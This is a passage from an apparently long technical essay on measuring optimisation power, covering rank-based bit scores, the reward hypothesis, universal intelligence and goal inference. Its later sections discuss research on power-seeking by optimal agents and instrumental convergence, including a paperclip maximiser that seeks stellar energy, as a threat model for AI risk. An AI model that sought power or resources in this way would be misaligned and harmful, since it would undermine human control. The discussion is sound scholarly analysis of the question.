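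The return also has no baseline. A return of 0.349 is the best possible if the shortest route takes eleven actions, but poor if it takes two. To judge how strongly the agent optimised, we still need to know how well something else would have done in its place.

### Why ranks do not add up

A ranking of states doesn't determine a ranking of sequences of states, so we can't simply apply the rank-based score, minus the logarithm of the baseline chance of doing at least as well, to each moment and then combine the results. For example, if the three outcomes are now states of the world, we can compare a steady run that spends two steps in the state worth 3 with a late run that spends one step in the state worth 0 and then one in the state worth 4.

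| How to combine the two steps | Steady run (3, 3) | Late run (0, 4) | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the final state | 3 | 4 | Late |
| Take the best state | 3 | 4 | Late |
| Take the worst state | 3 | 0 | Steady |
| Number the states 0, 1, 2 and add | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Add bits | 1.17 | 1.585 | Late |
| Add utilities | 6 | 4 | Steady |

The first four methods use only the order of the states, and they disagree. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* examines several of these repairs and finds an arbitrary choice in each. Using the final state requires deciding when the run ends. Waiting for the run to settle requires a test of when it has settled. Numbering the states assumes that the steps between neighbouring states are equal, which the post describes as an unjustified hack. One could also require that the state never gets worse, but that would exclude an agent that accepts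 a small loss now for a large gain later.

Bits are real numbers, so adding them avoids some of these problems. The post suggests running a reference agent to find the baseline probabilities of the states at each time, converting each state into bits, and adding up the bits with a discount. But this makes the bits an ordinary reward, and the agent that maximises this reward gets the highest score. The same thing happened when we averaged bits over chance, because adding and averaging both need numbers for how much better one state is than another.

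In a comment that the post quotes, Altair says that he never combines scores along a run, because the goodness of later states makes that of earlier ones irrelevant. If an agent values remembering that something happened, its memory is part of the final state, so the ordering can take account of it. But if someone cares that a promise was kept even when no trace of it remains, the ordering can take account of that only if the description of the final state includes its whole history.

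Altair measures progress between two moments. In his unfinished post *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, he proposes using "optimisation power" for bits gained per unit of time, as physicists use "power" for energy per unit of time. His group's wiki page *Optimization* uses the same definition. These gains can be added up over time. Moving from the state worth 0 to the state worth 3 gains 0.585 bits, and moving on to the state worth 4 gains 1 more, for a total of 1.585. But the intermediate values cancel out, so the total depends only on the first and last states. A run that reaches the best state, falls back to the worst and returns to the best has the same total as one that reaches the best state once.

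The rate of gain can still provide information that is missing from the total. Altair describes a run that gets worse for a while and then overtakes a run that improves steadily. He suggests that this pattern may indicate an agent, since an agent can foresee that a temporary loss will lead to a better result.

### The repeated-game puzzle

If each round has a numerical payoff, we can add the payoffs first and then calculate the rank-based score of the total. levin found that this leads to a puzzle. An agent that picks 8 from the numbers 1 to 10 scores 1.74 bits, as before. If the number is its payoff and it picks 8 in each of two rounds, its total is 16. Of the 100 possible pairs, 15 add up to at least 16, so the score is $-\log_2(15/100)$, or 2.74 bits.

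The score keeps growing as the game goes on:

| Rounds | Chance that a random player does at least as well | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 0.084 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 0.0028 | 8.47 |

The total has no upper limit, even though the agent found a mediocre answer once and then repeated it. levin suspected that the lack of a limit was an artefact of the definition and asked for a similar formula that has one.

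The score grows because the baseline, a random player, picks afresh in every round. Its average payoff settles near 5.5, so it becomes less and less likely to match an average of 8. In the long run each extra round adds about 0.6 bits. This amount is the reversed divergence from the previous section, which measures how improbable it is, per run, to do as well on average by chance. Dividing the score by the number of rounds therefore gives a figure that converges. This seems a reasonable fix if we want to know how well the agent plays a typical round.

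Kosoy suggested her baseline of random computer programs in reply to this puzzle. "Always pick 9" is a short program that beats the agent however long the game lasts. If it takes 20 bits to write, the agent can never score more than 20 bits.

A simpler baseline has the same effect. Suppose a quarter of random players choose one number and stick to it, while the others pick afresh each time. Of those who stick to one number, 30% do at least as well as the agent, however long the game is. A random player's chance of doing at least as well as the agent therefore never falls below 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which limits the score to 3.74 bits. This baseline treats "pick 8 every time" as one decision, which fits the intuition behind the puzzle.

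Discounting also limits the score, even if the random player picks afresh in every round. At $\gamma=0.5$, an agent that always picks 8 has a return of 8 + 4 + 2 + …, which never exceeds 16. A random player who opens with three tens has 10 + 5 + 2.5, or 17.5, after three rounds, and later rounds can't undo this lead. One random player in a thousand opens that way, so the agent's score can't exceed $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits.

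The true limit is lower, because many other openings are good enough. To find it, let $F(s)$ be the chance that a random player's return falls short of the perfect return of 20 by at most $s$. If the first pick falls short of 10 by $y$, the later picks may use up the remaining $s-y$, and since they count half as much,

$$F(s)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{y=0}^{9}F\bigl(2(s-y)\bigr).$$

High and low picks are equally likely, so $F(s)=1-F(18-s)$. The agent falls short by 4, and solving the equations gives $F(4)=27/395$, or about 0.068. Its score therefore approaches 3.87 bits as the game gets longer.

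The cap depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.9$, a random player needs fifteen opening tens to be sure of beating the agent, so the same argument gives a cap of about 50 bits. The cap disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Discounting solves the puzzle only by making later rounds matter less, so it doesn't help someone who cares equally about every round.

### Should scores add up?

Claude Shannon required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each. In 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought optimisation should probably satisfy a similar condition, but they left open how to formulate it. They considered sequences the most interesting direction for further work.

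One version of the condition applies to successive stages, where the result of each stage is the baseline for the next. A gain in expected utility meets this version if its unit stays fixed, because the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for Altair's bits. If the unit is the baseline's standard deviation, the gain generally fails the condition, because the unit changes with the baseline at each stage.

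Scores for independent tasks may also fail to add up. The two rounds of the number game are independent, and an eight in each scores 1.74 bits, but together they score only 2.74 bits when pairs are ranked by their total. The scores do add up under a stricter ordering, in which one pair of numbers is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good in *both* rounds. Only nine of the 100 pairs are then at least as good as two eights, so the score is 3.47 bits, exactly twice the score for one round. However, this ordering leaves many pairs incomparable. For example, a 10 and a 7 have a higher total than two eights, but neither pair is at least as good as the other in both rounds.

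The rank-based score adds up over independent tasks if a gain in one task can't make up for a loss in another, which a sum of rewards always allows. Discounted bits, which *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* defined the following year, add up over time for the same reason any reward does.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything worth calling a goal can be described as maximising a sum of rewards. If he is right, the difficulty of adding up orderings may not matter much.

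In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They start with preferences over histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and over lotteries that yield histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good.

If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility. The reward for a step can then be the increase in utility that it brings:

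$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $h\cdot t$ is that history followed by step $t$. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so in a sense the hypothesis already holds. But this reward may depend on the entire history, whereas a *Markov reward*, the kind that most reinforcement learning uses, depends only on the latest step.

A fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible. Let $A$ and $B$ be two possible futures, and let $t\cdot A$ be step $t$ followed by $A$. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, but in terms of utility it requires that

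$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A)-u(B)\bigr).$$

Putting the same step before two futures must multiply the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the step but not on the futures. If the factor is 1, the agent doesn't mind whether a delay comes before a good future or a bad one, given an equal chance of each.

Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each kind of step such that

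$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The total is the usual discounted return if $\gamma(t)$ is the same number below 1 at every step, and a plain sum of rewards if $\gamma(t)$ is always 1. A step with $\gamma(t)=0$ ends the run, because rewards after it don't count.

The idea of letting the discount vary comes from earlier work. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) considered an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up, and Pitis also assigned utilities to several routes with jumps. None of these preferences looks irrational, but they don't fit any fixed discount factor. Pitis calculated that rewards fitting the high path and the routes with jumps would give the low path a value of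 −30 and the middle path −20, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the low one.

Pitis used seven axioms to derive a more general rule, in which the discount depends on the state and the action. This is natural if we read the discount as a chance of survival, since some states are more dangerous than others. But Pitis also allows factors above 1, as long as there is enough discounting in the long run, and these can't be read as chances of survival because a probability can't be above 1. A factor above 1 means that the gap between two futures matters more when they follow the step than it would without the step.

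Pitis also proved that there is a decision problem with a fixed discount that gives the best policy its correct utility, though it may give worse policies the wrong utilities. This may be enough for an engineer who wants only the best policy, but not for measuring optimisation, because most agents fall short of the best policy and the measure has to rank them.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

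In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues start from the desired behaviour and look for a reward that produces it. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has to choose a reward that will make a learner, Bob, behave as she wants. Alice may have in mind a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. For some tasks of each kind, no Markov reward works.

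One example is a robot on a grid that has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markov reward puts the four acceptable policies above all others.

Another example has two states and two actions, and the agent has to take a different action in each state. Imagine someone who walks back and forth between two villages, A and B, and wants to go by the coast road and return by the hill road, or the other way round. There are four policies that use a fixed road in each direction. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the roads taken from A and from B, the return of a policy that starts at A is

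$$V=\frac{r_A+\gamma r_B}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Add up the returns of the two policies that change roads. The total contains the rewards for both roads from A and both roads from B. The two policies that stick to one road have exactly the same total, so

$$V(\text{coast, hill})+V(\text{hill, coast})=V(\text{coast, coast})+V(\text{hill, hill}).$$

Therefore, no choice of rewards or discount factor can make the two policies on the left both better than the two on the right.

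The task breaks the fifth axiom. The walker prefers to return by the hill after going out by the coast, and by the coast after going out by the hill, so the outward journey changes which return journey is better. The axiom lets it change only how much better one return journey is than the other. If the walker remembers the last road taken, so that it is part of the state, a reward of 1 for changing roads expresses the task exactly.

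Bowling and colleagues find a different kind of counterexample in the 2021 paper less convincing. In it, two policies differ only in what they do in a state that the agent never reaches. The policies produce the same histories, so they have the same return under any reward. Anyone who judges policies by what happens has no reason to prefer either one, so it seems fair to exclude such preferences.

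Tasks that no reward can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies in a set became more different from one another. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But even if a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

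Other ways of stating goals also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares a range of them and finds that linear temporal logic, which uses words such as "eventually", can express the walker's ordering but not some orderings that Markov rewards can express. Average reward can't express the goal of visiting a certain state at least once, because one visit doesn't change a long-run average.

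Several rewards together can specify more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards can single out that set. For the walker, we could count coast journeys and hill journeys separately and accept only policies that include at least one of each on every round trip.

### Incomparable goals, limits and priorities

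The theorem establishes which goals have a Markov reward, but not whether the other goals are reasonable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* takes up this question. The reward hypothesis is its third dogma. The first two are that researchers model environments and neglect agents, and that they treat learning as finding a solution, after which the agent can stop. The paper argues for abandoning those two but only qualifying the reward hypothesis, which it says hardly deserves to be called a dogma.

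They mainly doubt completeness. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure, just as a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball but not simply greater. A designer who writes down a reward has to settle all such comparisons, even if some have no correct answer. They also doubt independence, because it rules out some reasonable attitudes to risk.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things break both axioms. They accept the theorem but question whether it covers biological goals. Against completeness, they argue that evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and that there is no scale on which one is better than the other. This does not seem to count against the axiom, which is about one agent's preferences between its own possible futures. A grasshopper might rank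 all of its futures even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass.

Their argument about independence is stronger. A formula can combine several needs, such as hunger and thirst, into one number. But an animal's temperature and blood sugar have lethal limits, so some needs act as conditions to meet rather than quantities to maximise. Bowling and colleagues show how such a condition breaks the independence axiom with the example of an animal that wants as much food as possible, provided that its average safety score doesn't fall below zero.

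| Plan | Average food | Average safety | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 1 | −1 | No |
| Forage or hide, by a coin flip | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Half forage, half hide | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Half coin flip, half hide | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |

The coin flip is better than foraging, because foraging alone is too dangerous. If each is mixed equally with hiding, both mixtures are allowed, but the mixture of foraging and hiding yields twice as much food. The preference therefore reverses, which violates independence. If the animal can only forage or hide, its best policy is to choose at random, whereas an agent that maximises an expected reward never needs to randomise.

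One may still doubt that the limit should apply to an average, since an animal that forages and gets eaten gains nothing from the days it might have stayed at home. If the limit reflects a chance of death, a reward that counts death as a loss might describe the animal's interests better, and would satisfy independence.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, keep completeness and independence but drop continuity. They consider an outcome so bad that the agent will not accept any chance of it. If we add such a disaster to the three-outcome example, the agent prefers the outcome worth 0 for certain to the outcome worth 4 with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. No finite utility for the disaster can represent a refusal to accept any chance of it. If that utility is minus a million, for example, the agent will accept any chance of disaster below about four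 in a million in return for the outcome worth 4.

A pair of numbers works instead. The agent first compares the chances of avoiding disaster, and compares expected utility only if those chances are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that preferences of this general type lead to rewards that are lists of numbers, which the agent compares in order of priority. Van Roy's rule for Tetris, which compares average reward first and uses another quantity to break ties, has the same structure.

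In practice the difference may be small, because with a finite number of policies, a large enough penalty for disaster gives the same ranking as the pair of numbers. Since nearly every real action affects the chance of disaster, an agent that gave strict priority to avoiding it would almost never consider anything else. The walker's problem is harder to solve, because it arises with only four policies and no penalty removes it.

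Research on history-dependent preferences points towards using larger states instead of longer lists of rewards. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which an agent can evaluate its future step by step even if its attitudes to time and risk depend on its whole history. It then uses this result to replace the full history with a smaller state. The walker is an easy case because only the last road in its history matters.

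Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a frame of reference. Optimisation power is relative in a similar way, since every score depends on a baseline and an ordering.

### Optimising without a reward

An agent can therefore optimise an ordering that no reward of the usual kind represents. For example, suppose the walker's baseline chooses one of the four policies at random. The two that change roads tie for best, so a walker who follows either one is in the top half of the baseline and scores 1 bit. This calculation uses only the ordering of the policies, so it also works for the animal with a safety limit and the agent that puts avoiding disaster first, as long as we rank whole policies rather than average scores over outcomes.

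This doesn't contradict the proof that a measure with six reasonable properties must be a rescaled expected utility, because that proof assumes a utility function from the start. A utility function over whole histories can represent the walker's preferences, but a Markov reward can't. The animal and the agent that puts avoiding disaster above everything else have preferences over lotteries that no single utility function represents.

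Incomparable goals are harder to deal with. The rank-based score counts the results that are at least as good as the one achieved, and it isn't clear how to treat results that can't be compared with it. In the two-round number game, suppose that a gain in one round can't make up for a loss in the other. Nine of the 100 pairs are at least as good as two eights, which gives 3.47 bits. But 37 pairs, including the two eights themselves, are *not worse*, and counting all of those gives only 1.43 bits. Adding the payoffs makes every pair comparable and gives 2.74 bits, but it assumes a rate of exchange between the rounds that isn't part of the agent's preferences.

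## Scoring an agent across many environments and goals

The measures so far score an agent on one task at a time, but success at one task is poor evidence of a general ability to optimise, because the task may be easy. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe an environment that has a complicated structure but always gives the maximum reward. An agent has little hope of predicting what it will see next, yet every policy is optimal, including doing nothing.

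Comparing the agent with a random one would show whether the task is easy, but not whether the agent's answer was built in. A program whose author worked out the solution in advance can beat random behaviour by a wide margin without solving anything itself. Deep Blue is a milder case. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

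Luck can also make a worse agent score higher. Suppose someone points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note after each yes and keeping it after each no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes. If a yes to that note gets the player shot, only someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern is likely to survive. The sensible player still chose better, and would do better in most similar games. The standard remedy for all three problems is to average an agent's results over many environments.

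### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They set the goals through reward, as animal trainers do, because a machine may not understand instructions. An environment therefore includes a world and a rule for giving reward. They allow every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

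There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

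$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $E$ is the set of environments, $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect there. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess has a small weight and the machine can't do anything else. A simple learner that records which actions have paid best scores higher.

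AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts with the weights as its beliefs about which environment it is in, updates those beliefs as it observes the results of its actions, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can calculate the complexity of every environment.

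Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the whole sum as the agent's value in a single mixed environment. If we draw an environment at random, using the weights as probabilities, and don't tell the agent which one came up, its expected reward is $\Upsilon$. General optimising ability is therefore expected reward by definition here, with the expectation taken over both the choice of environment and chance within each one. If one of the environments is the three-outcome example, with rewards scaled to 0, 0.75 and 1, the sure action adds 0.75 times that environment's weight to the score and the gamble adds 0.5 times that weight.

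### A toy version

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons ten times, and each successful press earns a reward of 0.1. Under the three possible rules, a press is rewarded if it is on the left button, if it is on the right button, or if it differs from the one before (so the first press is never rewarded). We give these rules made-up complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and we ignore all other environments.

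| Agent | Left pays (1/2) | Right pays (1/4) | Changing pays (1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.431 |
| Alternator: left, right, left, … | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.488 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repeater: starts left, repeats a press that paid, otherwise changes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.788 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.825 |

The best possible agent is the toy equivalent of AIXI. It starts with the left button, which has the most weight, and keeps pressing it if that earns a reward. Otherwise, it presses right, which earns a reward under both of the remaining rules. It then presses right again, because the rule that rewards right has twice the weight of the rule that rewards changing buttons. If that press earns no reward, only the changing rule is left, and the agent alternates from then on.

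If the test used only the first rule, Always left, Repeater and the best possible agent would all get the maximum score. Averaging across the rules gives them different scores. Always left still beats Random because half the weight is on the first rule, the only one under which always choosing left is the best behaviour.

An agent with built-in answers can in principle score well even when its score is averaged over every computable environment. Leike and Hutter, who discount future rewards, prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by memorising AIXI's opening moves. At a discount factor of 0.9, copying the first 44 steps brings it within 0.01. Even if the environment can send only two different signals at each step, the table of moves needs about 18 trillion entries. Legg and Hutter accept a high score for such a table because they care only about how well an agent performs.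 Yudkowsky likewise left effort out of optimisation power.

### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. This hardly matters for a very complex string, but a 20-bit change alters an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In the toy version, suppose another machine makes "changing pays" the simplest rule, with a weight of 1/2, and gives "left pays" 1/4 and "right pays" 1/8. Alternator then overtakes Repeater, scoring 0.638 to Repeater's 0.613.

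Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, but expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter proved that the choice can matter almost without limit if the machine is unrestricted. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct an environment that behaves like the usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight.

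Suppose the threatening environment has ten times the weight of all the others together. Departing from the policy can then earn at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so an agent that expects more than this from doing nothing keeps doing nothing. It never finds out whether the threat is real, because doing nothing produces the same observations either way. If the threatening environment has enough weight, this policy's score can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum. Conversely, AIXI built for one reference machine can score almost nothing under another.

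These machines are contrived, but we could not exclude the one in this example by requiring that the reference machine and some ordinary machine can imitate each other with short programs. For the threat used here, the rigged machine needs at most four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The ordinary machine can imitate the rigged one using little more than descriptions of itself and of the policy, and "do nothing" has a short description. The requirement also assumes that we have already chosen the ordinary machine.

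Mixing all the universal machines doesn't avoid the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such mixtures produce the same class of weightings as single machines, so we would still have to decide how much weight each machine gets. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help AIXI overcome a bad starting point. The agent's score still depends on the machine, though.

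Others question the weighted sum itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up results from different environments assumes those results are comparable, which again raises the problem of finding an exchange rate between utilities. Legg and Hutter set a rate by limiting total reward to 1, but an environment where perfect play yields 0.5 then counts half as much as an equally simple one where it yields 1, for no obvious reason.

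Researchers still use the score as an ideal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use it to place human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one scale, though they stress that they don't mean it literally. They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses a much narrower set, a family of small worlds built from combinations of rules. The difficulty of a test depends on how many rules the researchers hold out and which ones.

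### A practical test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands, and used each program as an environment. The sampling favours short programs, so the rewards need no extra weighting when they are averaged. To avoid programs that never finish, they discarded any that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single round.

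The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, turning gains into losses. A random agent gains as much from one version as it loses from the other, so it scores zero on average. An agent's average reward is therefore also its average gain over random action. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's six conditions led to the same form, a gain in expected utility over a baseline.

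Legg and Veness tested several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 environments. In runs of 100,000 rounds, a random agent scored zero, and a program that tracks only the average reward of each action had the next lowest score. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. All the learners scored lower in shorter runs, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

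The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order in which programs output rewards and observations. This is encouraging, but these were all small changes to one simple language, so we can infer little from them about very different reference machines. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point.

### Agents with other goals

Jessica Taylor, who introduced quantilisers, raised a different objection in 2025. Universal intelligence measures success at getting reward, but a capable agent may have other goals. For example, a machine that turns everything into paperclips isn't stupid just because it makes few staples.

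In an extreme case, an agent understands its environment as well as AIXI does but uses that understanding to get as *little* reward as possible. Leike and Hutter point out that this agent gets the lowest possible score, and that scoring so low is just as hard as scoring high. In the toy version, it presses right first. If it gets a reward, it switches to left permanently. Otherwise it keeps pressing right, which is never rewarded under either of the remaining rules. It scores 0.025, far below Random's 0.431, although it draws inferences as well as the best possible agent.

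One response is to replace the reward with the agent's own utility function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI in this way, allowing any utility function over histories that satisfies a continuity condition. But to score an existing agent this way, we would have to know its utility function. If we could attribute any goal to an agent, every agent would look perfect at something, so Vanessa Kosoy's measure penalises complex goals. We can avoid having to identify the agent's goal by averaging over many goals it might have.

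### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. They define the POWER of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr],$$

where $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the return of the best policy from $s$ under reward function $R$, and the expectation is over reward functions drawn at random. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control the reward for where it already is, and the fraction at the front converts the return into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

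In the three-outcome example, suppose the outcomes are states in which the agent remains forever, and their utilities are replaced with random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 1. The sure action is worth $b$ and the gamble is worth $(a+c)/2$. The agent's POWER is the average of the larger of these two values, which is 31/48, or about 0.646. An agent with only one of these actions would have a POWER of 1/2, and one that could pick any outcome for certain would have 3/4.

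These numbers depend on the agent's position and not on its skill, because the calculation assumes that the agent acts optimally for every reward function. A skilled agent and an unskilled one facing the same choice therefore have the same POWER. An agent that always took the sure action, whatever the rewards, would average only 0.5. To measure its skill, we would have to compare that average with the 0.646 its position allows.

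POWER also depends on which reward functions are likely. If reward comes only from being in a certain dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare two states under every way of reassigning rewards among states. If one state offers a copy of all the other's useful options, it has more POWER than the other at least as often as it has less. They also prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that such theorems are too weak to support the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk.

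Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about. One position gives more power than another if its set contains all of the other's lotteries and more. But most choices open up some lotteries and close off others, so we often can't rank two positions without knowing the agent's goals. For example, we can't rank the sure action and the gamble by their sets alone, because neither makes the other's lottery available.

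Another of Tarsney's examples shows why a higher average can be a poor guide to what agents choose. The first option is a fixed lottery over three outcomes, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between two other lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and the other with (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If the outcomes' utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the second option has an average best value of 0.528, against 0.5 for the first. Yet an agent with random goals picks the second option only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, which happens half the time.

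Two papers on AI systems that protect people's power take a different kind of average. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses a model of a person's behaviour to estimate how well they can attain each possible goal, and expresses the combined result in bits. The result reflects some of the skill that POWER leaves out. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) lists conditions for combining the chances of attaining different goals. For example, unreachable goals should not affect the score, shifting ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, and scores for independent situations should add up.

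One formula that satisfies these three conditions is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squared chances of success. Two goals with a 50% chance each score −1 bit, while one certain goal and one impossible goal score 0, although the average chance is the same. But listing one certain goal as two goals raises the score from 0 to 1 bit, just as dividing outcomes more finely changed Yudkowsky's original count. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also offers a version that doesn't require a separate choice of goals.

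### Intelligence as achieving useful ends

Taylor's own definition is that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*, which help with almost any final goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both try to harness the energy of stars, so both can count as intelligent. The word "tends" allows for bad luck, much as averaging over environments does. Unlike POWER, this definition depends on what the agent does with its position.

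Taylor presents this as a rough proposal. It isn't yet a measure, because it doesn't specify which ends count or how to weigh them against each other, for example energy against knowledge. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) builds a measure of agency from two such ends, curiosity and empowerment (reliable control over a wide range of future states). The paper acknowledges that nobody has a precise list of instrumental goals. Someone also still has to choose the weights.

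Taylor's objection to universal intelligence also partly applies to this definition. An agent that wants to cease to exist as soon as possible has no use for energy or money, so it scores badly however skilfully it pursues that goal. Taylor acknowledges such goals and adds that very impatient agents would also seem unintelligent, because they don't build up resources. This flaw may be tolerable if such goals are rare.

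A harder problem is that many tasks end before resources become useful. A commenter pointed out that instrumental goals matter in games with many turns, but an agent can also show intelligence in a single move. The three-outcome example has only one move, and neither action gains anything for later use, so Taylor's definition can't distinguish an agent that takes the sure action from one that gambles.

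## Inferring the goal from the agent's behaviour

The measures so far all require a known goal, whether it is an ordering, a utility function or a reward. We know a chess program's goal because its programmers chose it. With an animal or a trained neural network, an observer often has only the behaviour to go on, and any behaviour maximises a reward of 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 for everything else. An agent that takes the gamble in the three-outcome example, for instance, maximises a reward of 1 for gambling and 0 otherwise. So we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it maximises some reward unless we rule out contrived rewards like these.

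In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues give the examples of a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°, which might have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock, which might have the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from behaviour, and they also cite a classic result that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another.

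Allowing only rewards for outcomes rules out a reward for gambling itself, but many other rewards still fit the agent's behaviour. If the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best 4, an agent that takes the sure action shows only that the middle outcome is worth at least 2. An experimenter could learn more by varying the odds of the gamble, as we did with the traveller, but this assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. An agent that switches to the gamble when the chance of the best outcome reaches 75% might value the middle outcome at 3, or at only 2 if it is irrationally afraid of gambles.

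### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

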